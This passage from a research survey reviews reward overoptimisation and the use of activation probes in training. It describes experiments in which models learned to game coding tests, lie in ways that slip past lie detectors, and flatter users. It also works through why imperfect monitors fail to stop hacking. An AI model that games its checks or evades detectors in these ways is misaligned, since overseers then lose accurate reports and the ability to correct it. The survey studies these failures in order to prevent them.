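Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all give another answer 2.3. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.6 against 2.3, because of a single outlying score. The second ranks higher if answers are judged by their lowest score, 2.3 against 1.9, or by the mean with a disagreement penalty of λ = 0.5, 2.3 against about 1.9.

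Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy, though the abstract gives a maximum of 70%. The gold score did not decline under the lowest-score or disagreement methods, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a single faulty member can pull the average up.

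Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered its gold score. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did little more than early stopping. Here a weak penalty was useful because the ensemble had already removed much of the overoptimisation.

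Training and running a full ensemble of reward models takes several times the computing resources of a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a less demanding design, in which one language model feeds three separate scoring layers. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. It also needed one pass through the training data, while the full ensemble's members took three.

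Neither design can help much with errors that all the members share. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one member rates it correctly. The five models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles began from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

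### Preference training without a separate reward model

In their 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms, Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation also leads to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate score to exploit. Performance again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The mathematics of the method explains why removing the reward model doesn't remove the proxy. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy is

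π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + τ log C

C is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. Any policy therefore defines a reward model that scores an answer based on how much more likely training has made it. Preference training fits this implicit reward to the labels, so the reward has any errors caused by too few or misleading labels.

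The implicit reward is also a poor warning signal. Leaving out the constant, its average over the policy's own answers is exactly τ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, so it is zero for the starting model and positive for any other policy, good or bad. A developer can use this average to measure how far the policy has moved, but needs a separate judge to find out whether the answers have improved.

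### Data size and the safe amount of KL

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but did not find a tidy law for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gold improvement is at most

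s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term reflects how much selection the KL budget allows. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the quality of any others. Using the data, the developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come close to this limit.

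The limit grows very slowly with data. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the largest improvement they could support by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The model implies that the safe amount of KL grows with log(pM). Using less wastes some of the data, and using more risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers. A KL limit that worked in one project may therefore be too high for another with much less preference data.

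To test the law, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached under best-of-n. For the smallest proxies with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve, because a curve in log M explained 99.0% and fitted the smallest proxies slightly better when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

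The experiments tested the height of the peak, so the rule for setting K still rests mainly on the theory. The researchers used best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, rather than training a policy. They increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of more data may come from a greater variety of prompts.

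The law describes the attainable gold score, not the gap. In the theoretical construction, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the two improve by the same amount on average and the gap is zero. This is not guaranteed for a real reward model trained on the same comparisons.

### A proxy–gold split in coding tasks

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang used hidden tests in place of a gold reward model. They trained several open models on about 3,200 programming problems and did most of their analysis on one with 14 billion parameters. The reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, and they left known weaknesses in the testing set-up. A complete set of tests supplied the gold score.

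The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 around training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of programs were hacks, defined as programs with a proxy score of at least 0.8 and a gold score below 0.1.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that would appear before the hacking. They collected a fixed set of programs that passed the proxy tests and failed the gold ones. At each stage of training, they asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what could explain a difference. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. Beigi and colleagues call these questions "direct probes", but they are prompts, and the score doesn't involve a classifier that reads the model's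 activations.

The warning score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached a sustained 25%. Both could have risen simply because training went on longer, so the researchers compared 200 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the warning score was low and 37% if it was high, so the score helped predict later hacking even when current hacking was rare.

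This forecast requires programs already known to pass the proxy and fail the gold tests, so someone must have found the proxy's weaknesses beforehand. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the runs, though they report that nearby thresholds give the same ordering.

Beigi and colleagues also used the difference-of-means method to fit directions in the model's activations to the same three abilities. Signals along these directions appeared a few steps before the corresponding answers did. But the researchers had fitted the directions at step 200, after hacking was well under way, so a developer could not have used them as an early warning in that run. Removing the directions from the activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and lowered ordinary coding accuracy only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. It also increased ordinary failures on the training tests, and the researchers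 do not present it as a clean remedy.

In another experiment, they switched the reward to the gold tests at step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the warning score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Behaviour had improved greatly on the gold tests, but the improvement depended on keeping those tests as the reward.

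### How the studies express a gap

The studies report related quantities on different scales, and few of them are a gap in the strict sense of one improvement minus another.

| Measure | Used by | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-score curve | Gao and colleagues; Coste and colleagues | how the target changes as optimisation increases | the gap, unless the proxy is on the same scale |
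| Win rate | Stiennon and colleagues | how often judges prefer the model's answers to a fixed alternative | differences between answers that nearly always win |
| Hack rate | Beigi and colleagues | how often an answer passes the proxy and fails the gold test | partial failures |
| KL at the peak | Gao and colleagues | how far the policy can move before the target falls | the size of the gap |

Gold-score curves contain the most information, but their units are arbitrary. The 30% and 75% figures from Coste and colleagues compare final gold scores with and without an ensemble, so they don't measure how much the gap shrank. These percentages also depend on where the gold model's zero lies. Aouad and colleagues divide gold and proxy improvements by different standard deviations, so the distance between their plotted curves isn't a calibrated measure of the gap either.

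Win rates are easier to interpret, but they compress large differences. If a reward model predicts a lead of 1 point in log-odds and the true lead is 0, the predicted win rate is 73% and the actual rate is 50%. If the predicted lead is 4 and the true lead is 3, the error is still 1 point, but the predicted win rate is 98% and the actual rate is 95%. A gap in win rates can therefore appear to shrink just because the model has become much better than the alternative.

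A hack rate depends on its cut-offs. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, every hack has a proxy score at least 0.7 above its gold score, but a program with a proxy score of 1 and a gold score of 0.2 does not count as a hack, even though the difference is 0.8. The researchers recorded such programs separately and found that they became more common before outright hacking became dominant, so a developer who tracked only the hack rate would have noticed late that the two scores were diverging. The experiment's two pass rates ended 0.74 apart, but that figure includes any difference that existed before training.

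The KL at the peak is useful for deciding when to stop, as long as the optimisation method stays the same, but it doesn't measure how much of the earlier improvement was real. For the noisy proxy with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the target never falls, so there is no peak, yet a fifth of the apparent improvement is illusory at every level of optimisation.

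## 2024 and 2025: probes enter the training signal

From 2024, researchers began to use probes in place of reward models. A reward model is itself a language model, so scoring every answer with one adds substantially to the compute needed for training. A probe needs almost no extra compute when the model has already produced the activations that the probe takes as input.

### Why score with a probe

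*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes simple probes trained on synthetic examples to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real-world datasets unlike their training data, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. The probes' compute savings over these models assume that the activations have already been computed. A developer who runs the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model needs an extra pass through that copy.

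Researchers also hope that activations contain information that the output does not. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes training a model to use a particular word whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this habit. A monitor that only questions the model may find no evidence of the habit in its replies. FAR.AI adds that a probe uses the model's own representations, so it does not require a second model that is both powerful and trustworthy. But a linear probe can read only what the activations encode linearly, and it may generalise worse than a language model with broad knowledge of the world. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* leaves open whether any dangerous states are detectable only from activations, so probes' lower compute use is a stronger argument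 for them than their access to information missing from the output.

An early design used a probe as a lightweight reward model. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear function to a model's internal representation of each candidate answer and used its score to decide which candidate to output. They proved that, as the number of candidates grows, this procedure becomes equivalent to maximising the probe's score under a KL constraint. The probe predicted the reward for the whole task, such as writing working code, whereas the later experiments used probes for a single concept.

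### A sycophancy penalty inside a reward model

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Labellers often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to reward sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to subtract this part of the reward. They fitted a linear probe to the reward model's activations as it processed an answer. They used 398 examples and kept a fifth of them for testing. One set of questions alone taught the probe to treat any agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions on which the user was sometimes right and counted agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic. At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of test examples correctly.

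The new reward for a text t was

R̂(t) = R(t) − λS(t)

where R is the original reward and S is the probe's sycophancy score. The researchers set λ so that, across 32 answers to the same prompt, λS varied three quarters as much as R on average. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the combined score has a standard deviation √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times that of R. Its correlation is then 0.8 with R and −0.6 with S. The best of 32 answers lies about 2.07 standard deviations above average on the combined score, so it should be about 1.7 standard deviations better than average on the original reward and have a sycophancy score about 1.2 standard deviations lower.

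Papadatos and Freedman optimised against R̂ using best-of-n sampling from a separate chat model, with n up to 32 (about 2.5 nats). The activations that the probe read for a given text were fixed, so optimisation could fail only by selecting texts that the probe misjudged.

For the independent measurement, the chat model commented on each poem three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 then judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the neutral one. The sycophancy score is the rate of more positive comments when the user claimed to like the poem minus the rate when the user claimed to dislike it, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero. One chat model, Starling-LM, was more positive for 70% of poems in the first case and 7% in the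 second, a difference of 63 percentage points.

In the main test, on 300 poems, selecting for the original reward made the feedback more sycophantic as n increased, while selecting for the penalised reward made it less sycophantic. With a smaller reward model, even the original reward reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further.

In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its choice in 17.5% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the comments, so they asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. The measure also covers only part of sycophancy, since a model that praised every poem equally would look unbiased. Despite these limits, GPT-4 assessed something different from what the probe scored, and its answers were not used in the selection.

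### A lie detector that decides who labels an answer

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct use of a probe. They assumed that a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive labellers, who notice every lie and prefer the truth. The developer runs a lie detector on each answer and sends the answers it flags to the expensive labellers.

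The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counted as deceptive if information earlier in the conversation directly contradicted it. The detector was a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They trained it on 5% of the conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. They could vary its sensitivity, the share of lies it caught, by moving its threshold.

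Formulas replaced the labellers. A truthful answer had a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. As in the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, the difference between two rewards gave the log-odds of a preference. The lie was therefore preferred in 73% of pairs if it went undetected and in 12% if the detector caught it. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, but FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, matches the calculation.) If the detector catches a share s of all lies, the labels favour the lie in a fraction of about 0.73 − 0.61s of pairs. They favour the truth overall once s exceeds about 38%. Above that point, a model does better by lying than by being honest only if it concentrates on lies that the detector misses.

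Two training methods used the same labels. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, a reward model learned to predict the labels. The policy then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. DPO trained the policy directly on the fixed pairs, without generating new answers. Under both methods, the detector affected the policy only through the labels.

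Developers might adopt such a scheme to save money, but the saving depends on how common lies are. When half of all answers are lies, a detector with 80% sensitivity sends so many answers to the expensive labellers that checking the same number at random would also remove the incentive to lie. When only 10% are lies and the developer fits a rougher detector on 300 examples, the scheme needs about 18,000 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. Checking that many answers at random would still leave an incentive to lie.

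### When the detector produced honesty and when it produced evasion

GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. The results for GRPO changed abruptly with the detector's sensitivity. At sensitivities above 80%, the policy lied in less than 25% of its answers, but at 60 to 70% it lied in more than 85%. Lies made up 8% of answers in one run with a sensitivity of 95%, and 93% in another with a sensitivity of 57%. The detector used in training missed almost all of these policies' lies.

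At 70% sensitivity, the labels favour the lie in only about 30% of pairs, so the policy could not have learned to lie in most answers just by copying this overall preference. At the lowest sensitivity tested, about 35%, the labels slightly favour lying, so a high rate of lying there need not involve evasion.

DPO's deception rate rose more gradually than GRPO's as detector sensitivity fell. It stayed below 25% for detectors that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic and never exceeded 65%. They argue that this is because GRPO lets the policy try several answers and find which get the highest reward, while DPO trains on one pair per prompt, which makes it hard to separate what makes a lie undetectable from everything else about the answer.

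A more accurate reward model made it harder to produce an honest policy. When the researchers trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, GRPO needed a sensitivity of about 75% to produce a mostly honest policy, compared with about 60% in the corresponding runs with the ordinary reward model. (The paper elsewhere puts the ordinary threshold nearer 70 or 75%.) Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, but their proxies were learning to imitate the gold standard. This reward model was learning to imitate labels that rewarded undetected lies, so greater accuracy made it more useful to a policy that lied.

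Raising the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.5 also reduced GRPO's deception rate from 95% to about 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies. With a detector that caught about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference, and for DPO it made no significant difference. At very low coefficients, the answers also became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty kept the policy near a mostly honest reference model, and a dishonest reference would not have offered the same protection. Cundy and Gleave compare coefficients rather than policies at equal KL, so their result doesn't show whether the penalty did more than early stopping would have.

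They also tried penalising whatever the detector flags, without asking an expensive labeller to check. This would save about 48,600 labels in a typical set-up, and the results were similar for detector sensitivities of 50 to 90%. Above 90%, deception seemed to increase again. The detector was now also flagging many honest answers, and these mistakes may have given the reward model more information about the detector. The researchers regard this result as preliminary.

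It is unclear how the findings would transfer to larger models. The policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when the detector's sensitivity exceeded 90%, but below that level honesty showed no clear trend with model size. Detectors improve with scale, reaching an AUROC of 0.995 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but larger reward models should need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

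### Training against toxicity probes

Some researchers object to any training on probes, partly out of concern that it ruins the probe as a detector. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this concern in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with no safety training respond to toxic comments from the internet. A RoBERTa text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression fitted to 500 responses, using activations averaged over the generated tokens.

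In the preference-based method, the starting model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The probe picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, and the model was then trained on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, RoBERTa was also used to pick the pairs. An ensemble version averaged the predictions of ten probes fitted to different data.

The supervised method trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising the probe's reading:

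loss = −log p(x) + λ × p_probe(h)

Here x is the training text, h is the model's average activation while processing it, and p_probe is the probability of toxicity. The aim was for the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Gradients passed through the probe, so this was an attached score. When the researchers had ten probes, they rotated through them one at a time.

Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, as well as held-out probes and refitted probes. They fitted the held-out probes before training the model but did not train against them, and they fitted the refitted probes to the trained model's activations.

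| Training | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from RoBERTa | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

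The starting model's toxicity rate was 0.22 to 0.23. DPO with probes reduced it by about a third, and the probes still separated toxic from non-toxic responses afterwards. Supervised training raised toxicity, and the probe penalty prevented only a small part of the increase.

The penalty's weak effect makes sense because the training text was fixed, so the penalty could not discourage the model from choosing toxic words. It could only change the activations the model formed while processing those words, which is the second of the two gradient terms that Fel and colleagues distinguish. Making the penalty stronger did not reliably reduce toxicity. With rotating probes, the toxicity rate was 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.34 at λ = 1,000, and it did not fall steadily in between.

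Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserved the probes because it has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, which encourages the model to keep the features the probes read. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the probe scored responses from the starting model before DPO began and never read the activations of the model in training, so training didn't reward changing them. This doesn't explain why probes did worse after DPO on RoBERTa's pairs, since RoBERTa never read those activations either.

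That difference may be partly noise. The study used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. The difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is less than one standard error, and the fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is less than two if the two samples are independent. Training without a probe penalty gave a rate of 0.38 in the main experiment and 0.40 in another comparison.

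The ensemble didn't reduce toxicity any further than a single probe, though under DPO its held-out and refitted probes scored higher. The ten probes' weights were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (identical directions would give 1). But all ten had learned from RoBERTa's labels, so they could share its errors. Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting makes an ensemble largely unnecessary. Their best evidence is the supervised run with one probe, where AUROC was 0.942 for the training probe and 0.973 for the refitted probes. Under DPO, the refitted probes did no better than the held-out ones.

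As Wehner and Fritz note, other researchers deliberately rewarded models for escaping detectors, and the models succeeded against some detectors but not others.

### Which gaps the judges could have seen

The judge in the sycophancy experiment was largely independent of the probe, so it could have revealed a failure to improve the feedback. But Papadatos and Freedman did not report how far the probe's score fell as n increased. The fall of 1.2 standard deviations calculated above is only a prediction, and we can't convert the probe's units to percentage points of positivity. The experiment supports the claim that the penalty reduced this form of sycophancy, but it can't show how much of the probe's apparent improvement was real.

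In the toxicity experiment, RoBERTa both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the trained models, as Gemini did in the work of Prasad and colleagues. When RoBERTa also picked the preference pairs, the model was optimised against its own judge, so the lowest rate in the table, 0.11, has no independent check. As the judge, RoBERTa could still have caught errors that only the probes made. But Wehner and Fritz report the probes' AUROC rather than their average scores, and they suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses alike, which would barely change the AUROC.

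Only Cundy and Gleave report most of the figures needed to calculate the gap. The share of answers that the detector passes and the share that GPT-4o labels honest are both percentages, so changes in them can be compared. The original model lied in about 22% of its answers. If the detector with 57% sensitivity caught 57% of those lies and raised no false alarms, it would have passed about 87% of the original model's answers. It passed nearly all of the trained model's answers. On that assumption, the detector's pass rate rose by roughly 13 points while judged honesty fell from 78% to 7%, so the gap is about 84 points. The same calculation gives a gap of at most 7 points for the run with 95% sensitivity.

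The larger figure reflects both the probe's weakness and the labels, which rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. A probe used only to reward honesty would not create that incentive. GPT-4o was not fully independent, because it was one of three models that had written the dataset's truthful and deceptive answers. But it agreed with the researchers' labels on 91 of 100 answers, and errors on that scale could not explain an 84-point gap.

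The judge also could not have detected a model becoming honest but less helpful, because the dataset had no measure of how useful an answer was. The main results came from running the detector on the original model's activations (frozen-base scoring). They show that the policy's text evaded the detector, but not whether the policy's own activations had changed in a way that would also mislead a probe.

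## Early 2026: probe scores used as rewards

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector influenced training only by determining who labelled an answer. Between December 2025 and June 2026, three projects included a probe's score in the reward. One taught a model to repair its false claims, and another kept a model from cheating on programming problems. The third made a model worse at arithmetic while the probe scored its answers as almost certainly correct. All three used detached scores, so the different results can't come from gradients passing through the probe.

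### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a developer wants to lower the average dishonesty score of a model's answers. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the answer y, let h_θ(y) be the activations it forms while processing y, and let s be the probe. The expected penalty is

L(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) × s(h_θ(y)), summed over all answers y

The weights appear twice, once in the probability of the answer and once in its activations. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

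∇L = Σ s(h_θ(y)) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇s(h_θ(y))

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns both sums into averages over answers that the model writes:

∇L = average of [s(h_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)] + average of [∇s(h_θ(y))]

Fel and colleagues distinguish two terms. The first changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the score of a given answer.

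Suppose a model answers a question honestly half the time and lies the other half. The probe gives the honest answer a dishonesty score of 0.2 and the lie a score of 0.8, so the expected penalty is 0.5. Training can reduce the penalty to 0.2 through the first term by making the model always honest, or through the second by lowering the lie's score to 0.2 while the model lies as often as before.

A detached score keeps only the first term, because the training software treats s as a plain number. Scoring with the frozen base model also keeps each text's score fixed as the trained model's weights change, so the probe works like an ordinary reward model and has the same weakness.

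That weakness lies in the first term. Suppose another lie is worded so that the probe scores it at 0.1. The first term favours this lie even over the honest answer. If training moved all the probability to this lie, the honesty implied by the probe's score would rise from 50% to 90%, while actual honesty would fall from 50% to zero. The gap would be 90 points, even though the probe would still give each text the same score.

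Training can find such an answer only if the model sometimes writes it, because the first term is estimated from sampled answers. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment in which the author planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that it accepted a particular kind of wrong answer. At first the model never gave that kind of answer, so it did not learn to cheat. After the author changed the prompts to make such answers more likely and made the problems harder to solve honestly, the cheating rate went from 0 to 100% in about five training steps. These were single runs on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the reward came from the checker instead of a probe. But the same limit applies to any detached score, so a probe's errors matter in reinforcement learning only when the model's samples include them.

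### Rewarding repairs to false claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to repair its own false claims. The model first wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions in fields such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up twice with web search. It found about 15 per answer unsupported. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims and another to predict which were false.

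Gemma then wrote candidate repairs for the false claims, and Gemini graded them. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections, which replace a false claim with a true one, and the other for retractions, which only withdraw it. All four probes were nonlinear and used attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens, to weigh activations from many positions.

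During training, a frozen copy of the starting model read each new answer, and the probes flagged any claim they rated at least 70% likely to be false. The policy made 32 attempts at repairing each flagged claim. Each attempt's reward was the probability of success given by the correction or retraction probe. The starting model also checked the text of each attempt. Unreadable attempts received −0.2, and vague ones received nothing. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65.

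The run lasted 360 steps, with a KL penalty weighted at 0.02. Every 192 steps, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured the distance from the starting model, so it limited how fast the policy changed more than how much it changed overall. Scoring the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

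The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of that reduction depends on keeping the probes running after training. The evaluation results, averaged over three training runs, show where the reduction comes from.

| Condition | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no repairs | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
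| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting claims that the repairs resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in the model's ordinary answers. The next 35 arise because the model makes fewer false claims when the text it is continuing contains a repair. The last 13 are the direct effect of the repairs, minus the errors they introduce.

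In the same set of results, the untrained model's false claims fall by about 31% when it uses the same probes and one repair attempt per claim. The trained model's fall by about 57%, so training accounts for roughly 25 points, and choosing the best of 32 attempts adds about one more. The researchers also fine-tuned the model, without any reward, on the repair data used to fit the probes. In the single run they evaluated, this reduced false claims by 39%, but it didn't reduce them in the model's ordinary answers.

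The evidence that training improved the repairs is clearer. Gemini judged 17% of the starting model's single attempts successful, compared with 52% of the trained model's. Because these rates come from Gemini's judgements rather than the probes, they show an improvement by Gemini's standard but not how much the probes overstated it.

Prasad and colleagues checked for side effects. A model could reduce its false claims by saying less, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Inserting repairs lowered this to 59.1. The drop explains little of the improvement, since the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though one general-knowledge score dropped by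 2 points. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair derailed the rest of the text.

The reward probes also still worked on the trained model after 360 steps of training against them. In best-of-32 selection, they picked successful repairs about 55% of the time using either model's activations.

The reward did not account for needless repairs to true claims. The two reward probes were trained only on attempts to repair false claims, and the model received no reward for leaving a flagged claim alone. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the starting model kept it in 29 to 44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. These needless repairs added about 0.9 errors per answer, while successful repairs resolved about 3.1 false claims. The damage was small because the monitor rarely flagged true claims. With a less precise monitor, the same behaviour would have done more harm,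 and the reward probes would not have detected it.

The probes were useful partly because they contained information that Gemma could not express in words. When Gemma rated its own repair attempts from 1 to 10, picking the highest-rated of 256 succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with about 34% when the probes were used to pick. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more. The researchers did not repeat that run with their final method, but the result suggests that the quality of the score mattered more than the amount of optimisation.

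Gemini supplied the probes' labels and also judged the claim count and the preference test, so these checks are only partly independent too. All seven authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they have a stake in the method. They attribute the result partly to frozen-base scoring and conclude that it was easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, but they add that further optimisation could change this.

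### A penalty for cheating on programming problems

Program tests give a judgement that doesn't depend on a language model. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues (2025) used them to compare a probe with other monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The testing set-up had a flaw that let a program interfere with its own grading. They counted an answer as a hack if it exploited the flaw and failed the full set of tests.

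The starting model hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning with no countermeasure, it hacked in 79%. In another 14%, it gave a correct program but also interfered with the grading. A model trained without the flaw hacked in about 0%.

Wong and colleagues tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty lowered the reward of any flagged answer by the amount given for passing the tests. Screening removed flagged answers from the update. The monitors were the full tests, the full tests with some verdicts deliberately flipped, a linear probe, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 with a rubric. The probe was trained to recognise hacks from the starting model's activations. They did three training runs for each combination.

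With the full tests as the monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than the model trained without the flaw. A good enough monitor can therefore stop the hacking without reducing ability, but a developer who had one could have used it as the reward.

The probe did almost as well. With the probe penalty, no run learned to hack, and the final hack rate was 0%. (The post later refers to a run that hacked despite a probe penalty, but its detailed account describes a screening run.) With probe screening, one of three runs learned to hack. Claude Haiku flagged 85 to 95% of hacks but was right about only half of all answers during training. Used as a penalty, it still gave some protection, but with screening, two of three runs learned to hack. Either way, the models became noticeably worse at programming.

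Surprisingly, the probe, which judged about 80% of answers correctly, did better than a monitor that used the full tests with enough verdicts flipped to lower its accuracy to about 90%. With the 90% monitor as a penalty, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. Most runs in the study ended with either almost no hacking or a hack rate of 40 to 60%, so an average over three runs is a poor predictor of a single run's hack rate.

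Some arithmetic explains why the 90% monitor could fail. A program that passed earned 3 points plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty took away the 3. A hack that escapes one time in ten therefore earns an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong program gets only 0.5 points, so a model that can't solve the problem still gets more reward by hacking. If the monitor catches a share r of hacks and raises no false alarms, the penalty must be at least 3/r to remove that advantage. For r = 0.9, that is 3.33 points, compared with 3 if the monitor caught every hack.

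For the same reason, a monitor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a penalty. In each probe-penalty run, at most 3 of roughly 51,000 answers were hacks. The probe's 80% accuracy therefore measures almost entirely how often it passed answers that were not hacks, and is almost no evidence of how many hacks it would have caught.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. Its errors may also have been less useful to the model than random ones. Random flips let through a tenth of every kind of hack, so every kind is sometimes rewarded. A probe's errors are consistent, so if it happens to catch the kinds of hack that the model tries first, none of them earns enough reward for training to reinforce it. The probe would then fail abruptly once the model found a kind it missed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

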